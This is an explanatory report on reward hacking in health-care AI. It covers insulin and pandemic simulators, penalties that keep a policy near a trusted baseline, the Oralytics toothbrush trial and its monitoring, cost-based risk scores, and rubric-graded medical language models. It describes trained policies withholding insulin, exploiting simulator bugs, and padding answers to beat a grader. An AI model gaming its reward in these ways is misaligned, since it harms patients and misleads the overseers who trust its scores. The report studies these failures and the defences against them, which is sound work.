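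Two health simulators, one of a patient with type 1 diabetes and one of COVID-19 spreading through a population, have become common tests for reward hacking. In both, policies trained on a proxy for the goal have done much worse on the goal itself than ordinary behaviour does. But researchers chose these proxies because they were flawed, so the results show how reward hacking can happen in health care but don't measure how often it does.

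### A patient whose insulin costs money

The diabetes simulator extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Its patient eats meals and wears a noisy blood glucose sensor. Every five minutes, the policy uses the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses to decide how much insulin to give. A full run covers 20 days of treatment, or 5,760 decisions.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the goal is to keep a standard measure of the patient's health risk low, while the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. Their base policy, or trusted policy, imitates a conventional automatic insulin controller.

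Low treatment cost, the proxy for good health, was correlated with it under the base policy. This is probably because a sensible controller gives the most insulin when glucose is high, so the cheapest moments tend to be the healthiest. Training on cost breaks this correlation, because the policy can also save money by withholding insulin from a patient who needs it.

Training began with a base policy that dosed insulin reasonably well and ended with a policy whose health risk was about eight times as high. Laidlaw and colleagues had adjusted the training settings to ensure that reward hacking would occur if they did nothing to prevent it. This is a fair way to test remedies, but the size of the failure does not predict what would happen with a real insulin pump.

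### An epidemic without politics

The pandemic simulator moves people between four groups: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Its designers based the population on Austin, Texas. Restrictions have five levels. Each day, the policy receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and tightens, relaxes or keeps the current restrictions.

The goal combines public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions. The proxy leaves out the political cost. This is a large omission, judging by the weights that Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) give in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The proxy has a weight of 10 on infections, 0.1 on keeping restrictions low and 0.01 on changing them smoothly. The goal adds political cost with a weight of 10, the same as infections. (The terms may be on different scales, so equal weights need not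 mean equal importance.)

Policies trained on this proxy imposed strict rules when few people were visibly ill. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, their overall penalty on the true goal was more than twice that of a base policy, which imitated a mix of real government strategies and hand-written rules.

Some epidemiologists might prefer the trained policy, because early restrictions can prevent a wave of infections. A government that cared only about health and the economy might be right to impose them. The policy failed because the simulator's goal includes public acceptance, and including it is a value judgement. The insulin policy is a clearer failure because it harmed the patient it was treating.

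### Larger models and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) published the first systematic study of these simulators, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four settings: the two health simulators, a traffic simulator and a video game. They then trained models of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

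Performance on the true goal fell for five of the nine rewards. In four of those five, it fell sharply, and the model's behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain size. For example, the traffic simulator rewarded a high average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Smaller models let cars merge onto a motorway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger models stopped cars on the slip road, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely but the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

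Three of the nine rewards concerned health.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true goal suffer? | Was there a sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetes | Health risk used in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

In the diabetes case, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the goal was a low expected bill, the reverse of the case that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied. The goal reflected the viewpoint of a patient who struggles to afford treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for dangerously low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger models reduced the risk of such visits but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger models must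 have used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented.

Pan and colleagues did not report that people became sicker in either of the two health cases where the goal suffered. In the pandemic case, the larger model tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The loss was political in that case and financial in the diabetes case. The best simulated evidence of harm to a patient's health therefore comes from the later version with the insulin-cost proxy.

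Even so, the sharp transition matters to anyone who plans to upgrade a model. A hospital could test a small model, find that the model's score and patients' health improve together, and then install a larger model with the same reward. If a transition lies between the two sizes, the test of the small model would give little warning. The evidence is only one transition in one health simulator, but retesting after an upgrade is a modest precaution.

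Better information can have a similar effect. When Pan and colleagues increased random testing in the simulated population, the policy received more accurate data on the epidemic. Its proxy score stayed about the same, but its performance on the true goal got slightly worse.

Pan and colleagues tested whether reward hacking happens only when the proxy is unrelated to the goal by comparing the two over 30 runs of each policy. In most cases, the proxy and the goal were clearly positively correlated, even under policies that had hacked the reward. A good correlation between a hospital's score and its patients' health therefore does not show that the score is safe to optimise.

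Pan and colleagues also tested whether detectors could pick out the bad policies without access to the true goal, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small trusted model. For the pandemic simulation, they had labelled six policies as problematic and seven as acceptable, which gives 42 pairs of one bad and one good policy. A detector that averaged the differences over the whole run ranked the bad policy as more suspicious in only 19 pairs, slightly worse than guessing. A detector that measured the average difference in another way got 25 pairs right, and one that used the range of the differences got 37.

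The bad policies may have acted unusually only at a few important moments, such as the start of a wave, which averaging would hide. But 13 policies are too few to show that the range is generally better, and it did poorly on one of the traffic tasks.

### How a slight under-dose adds up

Developers of language models commonly try to limit reward hacking by penalising a policy during training for choosing actions that a trusted policy would be unlikely to choose. This method can fail when a policy sets insulin doses, because a long series of nearly normal doses can leave a patient in a very abnormal condition.

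Suppose a trained policy always gives less insulin than the trusted policy would give the same patient at the same moment, by a quarter of the standard deviation of the trusted policy's doses. A single dose is then very weak evidence of which policy produced it. Suppose also that each shortfall leaves the patient's glucose 0.5 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise be.

After one decision, the effect is too small to notice. Five minutes later, the penalty again depends on how differently the two policies would dose the patient in the current condition, not on how the patient got there, and the policies still nearly agree. After a day, or 288 decisions, glucose has risen by 144 mg/dL, for example from a healthy 120 to a harmful 264, while the penalty has stayed tiny throughout.

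The trusted policy would normally respond to rising glucose with larger doses, which would slow this drift. But the trained policy can keep its penalty small by staying only slightly below those doses.

A penalty based on the patient's condition would detect the problem. Suppose that glucose is above 250 mg/dL for 1% of the time under the trusted policy and 50% of the time under the new one. To calculate the chi-squared divergence, we square the new policy's share of time in each condition, divide by the trusted policy's share, add the results and subtract 1:

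0.5² ÷ 0.01 + 0.5² ÷ 0.99 − 1 ≈ 24

If the doses follow bell curves, the same measure applied to a single dosing decision gives only about 0.06. Penalising the first number during training would strongly discourage the under-dosing, but penalising the second would barely affect it.

Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in the diabetes simulator. One policy gave doses close to the trusted policy's, slightly lower on average, but its patient's typical glucose was far outside the healthy range.

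They also proved that for almost any penalty based on actions alone, there is some situation in which a policy improves its penalised score while doing worse than the trusted policy on the true goal. Their proof uses a bad condition that is impossible to leave. For example, a patient might have a 1% chance of entering such a condition at each step under the trusted policy and a 2% chance under a new one. The policies' actions differ by one percentage point at each step, but after 100 steps the patient has a 63% chance of being in the bad condition under the trusted policy and an 87% chance under the new one.

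### Keeping patients in familiar conditions

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed penalising a policy for how much it changes the conditions that occur, or the combinations of conditions and actions, compared with the trusted policy. There is no simple formula for this change in a realistic simulator, so they estimated it by training a second model to distinguish situations that arise under the two policies. The training procedure subtracts a large amount from the reward when this model identifies a situation as typical of the new policy and rare under the trusted one. Training alternates between the new policy and the second model.

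The table shows the median result of five training runs, using the best version of each penalty. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training | Diabetes: health risk | Pandemic: overall penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None (trusted policy) | 72,600 | 12.26 |
| Proxy alone | 599,000 | 29.57 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual actions | 73,400 | 12.20 |
| Proxy with a penalty on unusual conditions | 47,600 | 10.24 |
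| True goal | 43,400 | 2.65 |

Penalising unusual actions prevented the disaster in both simulators but brought essentially no improvement over the trusted policy. Penalising unusual conditions did better. In the diabetes simulator, it achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true goal, even though the reward still emphasised cost.

In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only about 21%. This may be because the best pandemic policy leads to situations that the trusted policy rarely produced. If so, a penalty on unfamiliar situations would prevent good innovations as well as bad ones.

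The penalty also has to be the right strength. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 63 combinations of penalty and strength in the diabetes simulator. None of the 21 that penalised unusual actions beat the trusted policy, and only 10 of the 42 that penalised unusual conditions did. The most successful type of penalty worked well across a fivefold range of strengths. Weaker penalties allowed reward hacking, and the strongest one tested also did worse than the trusted policy.

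The figures in the table come from the settings that did best on the true goal. A hospital that couldn't measure the goal wouldn't know which settings those were. The theory does suggest what strength to use, but this depends on the correlation between the proxy and the goal, which is also unknown until someone measures the goal.

### Repairing the reward with comparisons

A penalty leaves the faulty reward in place and limits how far a policy can go in pursuing it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tried to correct the reward itself. Their method trains a policy on the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy. A person then sees pairs of results, one from each policy, and chooses the better result in each pair. A model learns a correction to the reward from these choices, and the process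 repeats.

The method is designed to change the original reward as little as possible. It discourages corrections to pairs of results that the original reward ranked correctly. When the original reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward for the worse result over raising it for the better one. This suits cases where the designer's reward is mostly sensible but gives far too much credit to one bad strategy, such as saving on insulin.

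The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in both health simulators. After two rounds of repair, these policies also did much better than the alternatives, which included the best of Laidlaw's penalties and several other methods that learned from comparisons. The penalties were at a disadvantage in the diabetes simulator, where the reference policy was mediocre because it had learned from only a handful of examples. Keeping a new policy close to it limited how good the new policy could become.

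Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the reference policy mainly needs to provide a useful contrast. Even a randomly initialised policy worked about as well. A good baseline is therefore unnecessary, but only where random treatment is acceptable, which in practice means in a simulator.

The main drawback is the amount of human judgement the method needs. Each round used 1,521 comparisons for diabetes and 6,241 for the pandemic. In the diabetes simulator, each item being compared covered up to nearly a week of glucose readings and doses. If a specialist took one minute per comparison, a round would take about 25 hours for diabetes and 104 hours for the pandemic. Instead of specialists, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a program that applied the true goal and made occasional random mistakes. Real specialists might disagree with each other or be swayed by whatever is easiest to see in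 a chart. In a simple test outside the health simulators, a large increase in random mistakes made the method less effective.

The repaired diabetes reward also stopped working when a new policy trained on it for much longer than the policies used during the repair. The new policy did well after about as much training as those policies had, then got worse. The comparisons had corrected the faults that the earlier policies exposed, and longer training presumably exposed others. A hospital that bought a repaired reward would therefore need to know how long a policy could train on it before getting worse.

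### Training against the worst plausible goal

Liu and colleagues dealt with the uncertainty about the goal more directly. They assumed that the true goal has a certain correlation with the proxy under a trusted policy, and considered every goal that fits this assumption. They then trained a policy to do as well as possible on whichever of those goals it would score worst on.

This sounds like an enormous calculation, but the worst case has a fairly simple formula:

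guaranteed gain on the goal = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − proxy gain²)

As in Laidlaw's formula, r is the correlation and D is the distance from the trusted policy. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a D of 1, the newer formula guarantees a gain of 0.8, compared with 0.5 under Laidlaw's. If D is 2, the guaranteed gain is −0.24 instead of −0.25. The newer formula gives a better guarantee when the proxy gain is large relative to D, but it hardly helps when the policy has changed a lot for a small gain.

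Liu and colleagues found that their policies had better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method in both health simulators and were competitive on the actual goal. They also scored pandemic policies against 1,000 randomly chosen goals at each of several levels of correlation. Their main method had the highest average score and the least variation across a wide range of levels. The trusted policy had the lowest average, so the main method was cautious without simply copying it.

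A second version of the method assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the level of restrictions. It shows which weights would hurt a policy most, which could help designers find weak points in a reward. But it performed worse when the goal included features that were missing during training. In the pandemic simulator, the missing feature is political cost, which the proxy's designers forgot to include.

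Both versions need an assumed correlation, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best value. They trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, 0.9 for diabetes and 0.7 for the pandemic. This procedure doesn't require knowing the true goal, but the guarantee holds only if the real correlation is as high as assumed, and assuming a higher correlation makes the worst case look better.

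Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in Laidlaw's method, which their own method shares to some extent. Both use a second model to recognise unfamiliar situations, and Laidlaw's original procedure trained that model too little. Training it for longer made the resulting policies more robust. But in the two health simulators, the second model classified no situations as completely unfamiliar under any policy. They suggest that it may have been insufficiently trained or unable to recognise rare events, which could be the most dangerous ones for a patient.

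### What a hospital would have to supply

These remedies all need another policy for comparison, and two of them need that policy to be reasonably safe. For insulin dosing, a hospital could use its existing treatment protocol or train a model to imitate its clinicians. A baseline would be harder to find for a new kind of decision, such as when to send a patient a toothbrushing reminder. The hospital could start by sending no reminders, but then it would have no data on what happens after one. It could reasonably send them at random for a while, though choosing insulin doses that way would be unacceptable.

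A penalty on unusual conditions also works only if the system records the conditions that matter. For diabetes, glucose sensors provide that record. A system that recorded insulin doses but not glucose could not detect the drift described above, however good its algorithm was.

The correlation between the proxy and the goal is perhaps the easiest missing information to obtain. A hospital could measure the true goal carefully in a sample of patients under ordinary care, for example by having clinicians review charts or by following patients for longer than usual. Measuring it in every patient would be expensive, but a few hundred might be affordable. This sample would not show how the correlation changes once a policy starts exploiting the proxy, so the hospital would have to repeat the measurement after installing the system.

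Most hospitals also lack a simulator of their own patients, and a simulator can introduce new faults. In the video game that Pan and colleagues used, some models found a bug that froze their plane at the start of a level, which earned them a high score for surviving without shooting. A medical simulator could have similar faults. In the diabetes experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, every reward after a simulated patient's death is zero. If the reward counted only treatment costs, a policy could score higher when patients died, because death would end the spending. The designers would have to add a penalty for death to prevent this.

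## What happens when a learning algorithm is told to raise a hygiene score?

Oralytics is an app that prompts people to brush their teeth. Twice a day its algorithm decides whether to send a prompt, and it learns from the readings of a sensor toothbrush. A team from Harvard, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and other universities tested the app in a clinical trial and has published the algorithm's reward, its safeguards and many of its faults. The team's papers report no reward hacking. But the monitoring mainly checked whether the software ran as designed, and it would have missed most kinds of false brushing score.

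### The trial

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from UCLA dental clinics. The algorithm made 140 decisions for each person over 70 days. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven participants, leaving 72 people and 10,080 decisions to analyse.

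The algorithm could send a notification shortly before a participant's usual morning and evening brushing times. Some notifications gave feedback on earlier brushing, and others were about winning a gift for the participant or for a charity. To decide whether to send one, the algorithm used the time of day, the person's brushing over the past week, how many notifications they had recently received, and whether they had opened the app the day before. It estimated how much a notification would raise the reward and converted the estimate into a probability of sending one. Every Sunday it updated its estimates using data from all participants.

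This kind of algorithm, a contextual bandit, optimizes only for the reward that follows each decision. The team considered one that also accounts for later rewards, but 140 noisy decisions per person seemed too few to learn how a prompt today would affect someone's brushing next week.

### How the brushing score works

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out the score that the team wanted to raise:

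brushing quality = seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180

Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. A missed session scores 0. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the team capped the score at 180 so that the algorithm would not encourage over-brushing. Very long sessions occur even without prompts. In *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report an uncapped score of 473 from an earlier study of 31 people who received none.

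Even with the cap, the highest score does not quite match the best brushing. Three minutes of brushing still scores 50% more than the recommended two. And because the cap applies after the deduction for pressure, four minutes of brushing with one minute of pressing too hard earns the full 180, while two gentle minutes earn 120. Few people are likely to brush like that.

The team first chose to score brushing on a fuller measure of quality from the toothbrush's sensors, according to Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*. That measure was available only if the toothbrush's dock was plugged in and the person stood within a few feet of it, which is awkward in a shared bathroom. So the team switched to scoring duration alone, then added brushing pressure once it had a better toothbrush.

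The final score is still narrower than the trial's registered aim because it leaves out coverage of the mouth's four quadrants. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Micro Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions*, a copy of the registration, describes the target as two two-minute sessions a day, covering all four quadrants.

### Why fewer prompts can mean more brushing

The algorithm's reward was the brushing score minus a penalty for prompts likely to wear people out. The penalty matters for a hypothetical participant, Rosa, who brushes for 115 seconds without a prompt and 10 seconds longer with one. The effect lasts if she gets a prompt before half her sessions, but it halves each week if she gets one before every session, because she learns to ignore them.

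| Week | Extra seconds if prompted before all 14 sessions | Extra seconds if prompted before 7 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 35 | 70 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 70 |
| Total over 10 weeks | about 280 | 700 |

An algorithm that considers one session at a time would choose the worse plan, because it doesn't account for how today's prompt makes next week's less effective. At each session, prompting brings a small gain and staying silent brings none, so the algorithm prompts.

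In the team's design, the algorithm lost points for prompting someone who had recently brushed well (a weighted average above 111 seconds) and had received prompts more than about half the time. It also lost points for prompting anyone who had received prompts more than about 80% of the time. The team planned to set each penalty at 100 points but intended to reconsider before the trial. With that penalty, once Rosa has had too many prompts, the algorithm gains 10 points and loses 100 for sending another, which strongly discourages it from doing so.

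Trella and colleagues tested different penalties on simulated participants. After too many prompts, some participants stopped responding to them entirely, while others became only a fifth less responsive. The algorithm with no penalty had the worst brushing scores in every setting, both on average and among the people who brushed least. This evidence for the penalty is weaker than it appears, because the simulated participants lost interest at exactly the thresholds that triggered it. The simulations show that the penalty works if the team guessed correctly when people tire of prompts.

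The penalty corrects the algorithm's failure to account for later effects, but it does not make the brushing score a better guide to dental health. An algorithm that wore Rosa out would fail even at raising her brushing score, because her total over ten weeks would fall.

Oralytics also avoids the flaw in the imaginary hand hygiene reminders, where the algorithm's score rose by a point whenever someone cleaned their hands after a reminder. The Oralytics algorithm receives the brushing score whether or not it sent a prompt, and it learns from the difference between the scores with and without one. Prompting a person who was about to brush for two minutes anyway doesn't add to that difference.

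### What the toothbrush cannot see

The true goal is healthier teeth and gums, and brushing is a process measure. The score could rise in several ways without teeth or gums getting healthier, and the team dealt with some of them.

| How the score could mislead | What the team did about it |
|---|---|
| Brushing for far too long | Capped the score at 180 |
| Pressing too hard | Deducted those seconds |
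| Too many prompts now, less response later | Added the penalty |
| Brushing only some of the teeth | Considered a measure of coverage, then left it out |
| Poor technique, such as missing the gum line | Nothing in the score |
| Someone else using the brush, or the brush running outside the mouth | Nothing in the score |
| Gum disease or decay despite regular brushing | Nothing in the score |

The team left out coverage because the toothbrush did not record it reliably. In the pilot phase of an earlier study, the data were present in only about 82% of sessions.

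A toothbrush left running on a shelf could be a particular problem, since nobody would be pressing it too hard. Whether it would earn points depends on how the manufacturer's software detects brushing, which the team could not control. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that Oralytics received data that an outside company had already processed, so the monitoring could check the format but not the original measurement.

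The score can also mislead when nobody is trying to game it. Participants in the trial recorded no brushing at about 48% of decision points. The sessions they did record averaged 131, above the recommended two minutes, so most of the room for improvement was in the missing sessions. Some of those were presumably real lapses, but people may also have used another toothbrush. If a prompt reminded someone to pick up the sensor toothbrush instead of an ordinary one, the score would rise from 0 to perhaps 130 with no extra brushing, and the algorithm would learn that the prompt had worked.

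A measure from outside the toothbrush, such as plaque, could help separate these cases, because leaving a toothbrush running does not remove plaque. *Monetary incentives for improving smartphone-measured oral hygiene behaviors in young children*, a pilot trial in Los Angeles that paid families for brushing recorded by Bluetooth, also tried measuring plaque from photographs.

### Registration and random prompts

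The team registered the trial publicly in November 2022, before the main study began, and designed the algorithm to run without major changes. This made it harder for anyone to quietly adjust the reward until the results looked good. But if, in the third month, participants had found an easy way to raise their scores, the team could not have rewritten the reward without risking the trial's validity.

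Each decision about whether to prompt was also partly random. An early design kept the probability of a prompt between 35% and 75%, and the trial's version also kept it away from 0 and 100%. These limits restrict how far the algorithm can follow any one strategy, good or bad.

Sending prompts at random also lets researchers estimate their effect. Suppose people in similar situations average 75 points after a prompt and 69 without one. Since chance decided who got the prompt, the six-point difference is an estimate of its effect. Comparing heavily and lightly prompted people would be much less reliable, because the algorithm might have sent more prompts to people who brushed badly.

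However, randomisation does not separate real brushing from false brushing. If two of those six points came from people leaving the brush running while they looked for a towel, the estimate would still be six. It would correctly measure the effect of prompts on the score but overstate their effect on brushing.

### What happened when the software failed

The team planned fallback rules for technical failures. Every morning the system produced a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, and if a phone could not get the new schedule, it used the last one it had received. If the system could not build a schedule properly, it chose each prompt with a probability of 50%. If data arrived damaged or late, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

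The trial needed all three rules.

| Fault | Dates | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's service went down | 16–17 November 2023 | 23 | Last saved schedule |
| The algorithm's service went down | 24–25 January 2024 | 24 | Last saved schedule |
| The service could not read its own database | 30 October and 17 November 2023, 21 February 2024 | 1, 1 and 5 | Prompts at 50% |
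| Data on app use did not arrive | 25–30 November and 15–16 December 2023 | 1 each time | Data stored but not used for learning |

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain how the team looked for such faults. They use "algorithm fidelity" to mean that an algorithm protects participants and preserves data that scientists can use afterwards. They ranked possible problems by severity:

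- Red problems harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, for example by sending far too many prompts.
- Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly.
- Green problems need only documentation, so that analysts can allow for them later.

Automatic emails alerted staff to many of the faults, and staff also checked a dashboard every day. One email led the team to find that, as more participants joined the trial, the algorithm's service had exceeded its per-minute limit on data requests and begun receiving empty replies. The engineers fixed this by making the requests more efficient.

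Staff found another fault themselves early in the trial, when the dashboard showed that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the program that relayed its decisions had not waited long enough for them and had sent blank schedules to some participants' phones. If nobody had noticed, the algorithm might have treated the undelivered prompts as ineffective.

Trella and colleagues report that the checks never found an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the permitted range. But the monitoring was incomplete. The published table of faults omits the error that spoiled seven participants' data, about 9% of the total, although protecting the data was one of the monitoring's two purposes.

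### What the algorithm learned

In the 2024 deployment paper, Trella and colleagues examined whether the algorithm had learned when prompts were useful. They looked at 16 situations, made by combining two values for each of the four facts that the algorithm used. The paper did not cover the trial's main analysis, which will estimate whether prompts improved brushing.

When the algorithm appears to have learned that prompting helps in a particular situation, the pattern could easily be luck. To test this, the team built a simulator from the trial's data, removed any benefit of prompting in that situation, and simulated the trial 500 times. If the same pattern still appeared often, it was probably chance. The team highlighted three situations.

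| Time | Recent brushing score | Recent prompts | Opened the app the day before | Apparent lesson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | About 28 | 20% of the time | No | Prompting helps | Probably real |
| Morning | About 100 | 45% of the time | Yes | Prompting does not help | Probably real |
| Morning | About 28 | 45% of the time | No | Prompting helps | Probably chance |

The two lessons that survived make sense. A prompt can do more for someone who has been brushing badly and has heard little from the app than for someone already doing well. But in this analysis, "helps" means that a prompt raises the reward, which includes the penalty. The second situation lies just below the planned thresholds for the penalty, and the algorithm fitted one simple formula to all situations. Penalties in neighbouring situations could therefore have lowered its estimate of a prompt's benefit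 in this one, even if prompts did lengthen brushing a little.

The team also built the simulator so that a prompt could never make the next brushing session worse, because they considered a negative effect nonsensical. Yet when Trella and colleagues analysed a pilot with nine participants, one of their estimates suggested that prompts did reduce brushing. They set it aside on scientific grounds, which is defensible with so few people. The algorithm in the trial could still learn that prompts were harmful, but the team could not have discovered this from the simulations.

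Personalisation seems to have mattered little. The algorithm applied the same formula to everyone, and when the team simulated a separate algorithm for each participant, the average brushing score was 69.4 instead of 69.7. Because the algorithm pooled everyone's data, a participant who faked every session would supply only about a seventieth of it, but whatever the algorithm learned from the fakes would influence the prompts sent to everyone else.

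### Would anyone have noticed gaming?

The Oralytics papers report no gaming by participants or by the algorithm, and describe no test designed to find it. Trella and colleagues count only technological failures, such as damaged data, as learning problems. They exclude what they call "logical factors", such as a poor starting point for the algorithm. An algorithm that received correct data, sent a normal number of prompts and raised a misleading score would have caused no alarm.

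There are reasons to think any gaming was limited. The algorithm could only send a prompt or not, and its formula had 15 adjustable numbers, so it had little scope to learn an elaborate trick. In the simulators of Pan and colleagues, larger models often did worse on the true goal. The participants were also not hospital staff whose managers would see their scores. But they could see their own duration, coverage and score in the app, and if the gifts depended on recorded brushing, some would have had a reason to fake it.

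The team could still look for some kinds of gaming, because it saved the raw sensor data used to calculate the reward. For instance, it could check whether prompts that lengthened brushing also led people to cover more of the mouth. If sessions got longer but people still missed the same quadrants, the score would overstate the benefit of the extra seconds. This check wouldn't work for sessions without coverage data, and it couldn't show who was holding the brush. Only a dental examination or something similar would show whether anyone's gums were healthier.

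MiWaves, a related trial that shared some of the same researchers, had a wider gap between its reward and its goal. It aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25, but it rewarded its algorithm for their engagement with the app and its prompts. A person could use the app more without using less cannabis. On the first day, staff removed some participants they had found to be fraudulent but did not pass the change to the algorithm, which gave one person a decision meant for another. The removed participants had cheated to get into the study, not to game a score, but their fraud shows that even a small health trial can attract people who supply false information.

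### The second phase

The team expected to start a second phase of Oralytics in spring 2025, but it began later. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registration last updated in December 2025, lists a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. The team has not yet published results from the trial.

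The new trial will compare people with and without Oralytics. The first trial could compare only moments with and without a prompt, because everyone in it had the app. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, the new trial will randomly assign 230 adults to receive either ordinary brushing instructions or the same instructions plus coaching from the app. Both groups will use the sensor toothbrush for 19 weeks.

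The trial's main outcome is how often and how long people brush, again measured by the toothbrush. Participants will know which group they are in, and those with the app will receive prompts, feedback and small incentives to brush. If this leads some of them to use the sensor toothbrush instead of an ordinary one, or to leave it running, the trial will count the difference as a benefit of the app. Examining the teeth of even a sample from each group would help show how much of any improvement was real.

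## Do clinical prediction and language models exploit their own scores?

Medical language models exploit their scores in training experiments. Several 2026 studies trained models to answer medical questions, using an automated checklist to score the answers. The scores rose, but the answers became longer and, on other measures, worse. The judges in these studies were mostly other language models rather than clinicians, and the trained models were experimental and not used by patients. Prediction models that hospitals use have a different problem. They can be designed to predict the wrong outcome, even if they don't exploit their scores.

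### A model that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known case is a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that such programmes have limited places and try to give them to people with complex medical needs. The tools often rank patients by the predicted cost of their future care, using cost as the model's label (the quantity it learns to predict) in place of need.

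Cost is a poor stand-in for medical need when some people have trouble getting care. Suppose two patients have equally severe heart failure. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher for extra help, although both need it equally.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that Black patients were less likely to get extra help than White patients with the same level of need. Removing the bias would have raised Black patients' share of those getting help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

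This was a proxy failure, not gaming. Nobody had found an easy way to raise a score, and the model did what its developers had trained it to do. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. The fault was in the label, so a more accurate model would have had it too. It would have been gaming if, say, a clinic had ordered needless tests to raise its patients' predicted costs and win them places. An auditor looking for that kind of behaviour would have missed the fault in the label.

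Obermeyer's team later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which also notes that the original finding came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Other researchers have since built tools to detect distorted labels. The tool in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares possible labels, such as total costs and active chronic conditions, and needed only 1,024 patients to identify the less biased one. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reported that there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use.

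### Goals that change to fit the tool

Hospital records often lack exactly what a developer wants to predict. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) examined published designs for clinical decision support tools with invalid prediction targets. They found that what developers chose to predict could depend on the available data, and that this could leave a tool unable to meet its clinical goal. Developers then cited other goals to justify continuing, and imprecise descriptions of what a tool did could hide its limits.

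For example, a hospital might want a tool that finds infections before doctors do. Its records don't show when each infection began, but they do show when doctors prescribed antibiotics, so the developers train the tool to predict prescriptions instead. The tool then learns to predict the infections that doctors already notice. When it fails to find the ones they miss, the developers could say that it helps the pharmacy plan its stock, or that it "supports infection management".

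Here, unlike in metric gaming, the developers keep the score but change what the tool is meant to do. This isn't necessarily dishonest, because a tool that fails at one job may be useful for another. But a hospital that wanted to catch infections earlier still lacks a tool for that. Kernahan and colleagues deliberately studied tools with this problem, so their work doesn't show how common it is.

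### A treatment model that under-treated the sickest

Some clinical models learn from a reward instead of a label. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model that learned from intensive care records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its reward fell when a patient's organ failure score was high or rising. The model learned to recommend less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis.

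Missing data explain this behavior better than reward hacking does. Doctors had treated the severe cases aggressively, and those patients still had bad scores because they were so ill. The records contained no similar patients who went without treatment, so the model could not learn that severely ill patients would have done worse untreated.

Riachi and colleagues also suggest that a model that chose tests as well as treatments might avoid ordering blood tests, because a test could reveal a worsening infection and lower its reward. That would be reward hacking, but it is only a conjecture. Most of the healthcare models they reviewed made only treatment decisions, such as how much fluid to give, and could not choose tests.

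### How a checklist becomes a reward

Language models provide much more direct evidence. Developers can't check medical advice automatically the way they can check a sum, so many write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

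Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has ten one-point criteria, one of which is saying clearly when the baby needs emergency care. A short answer that meets that criterion and two others scores 3. A two-page answer that leaves out the emergency advice but mentions fluids, thermometers, clothing and five other things scores 8, so training will favour it.

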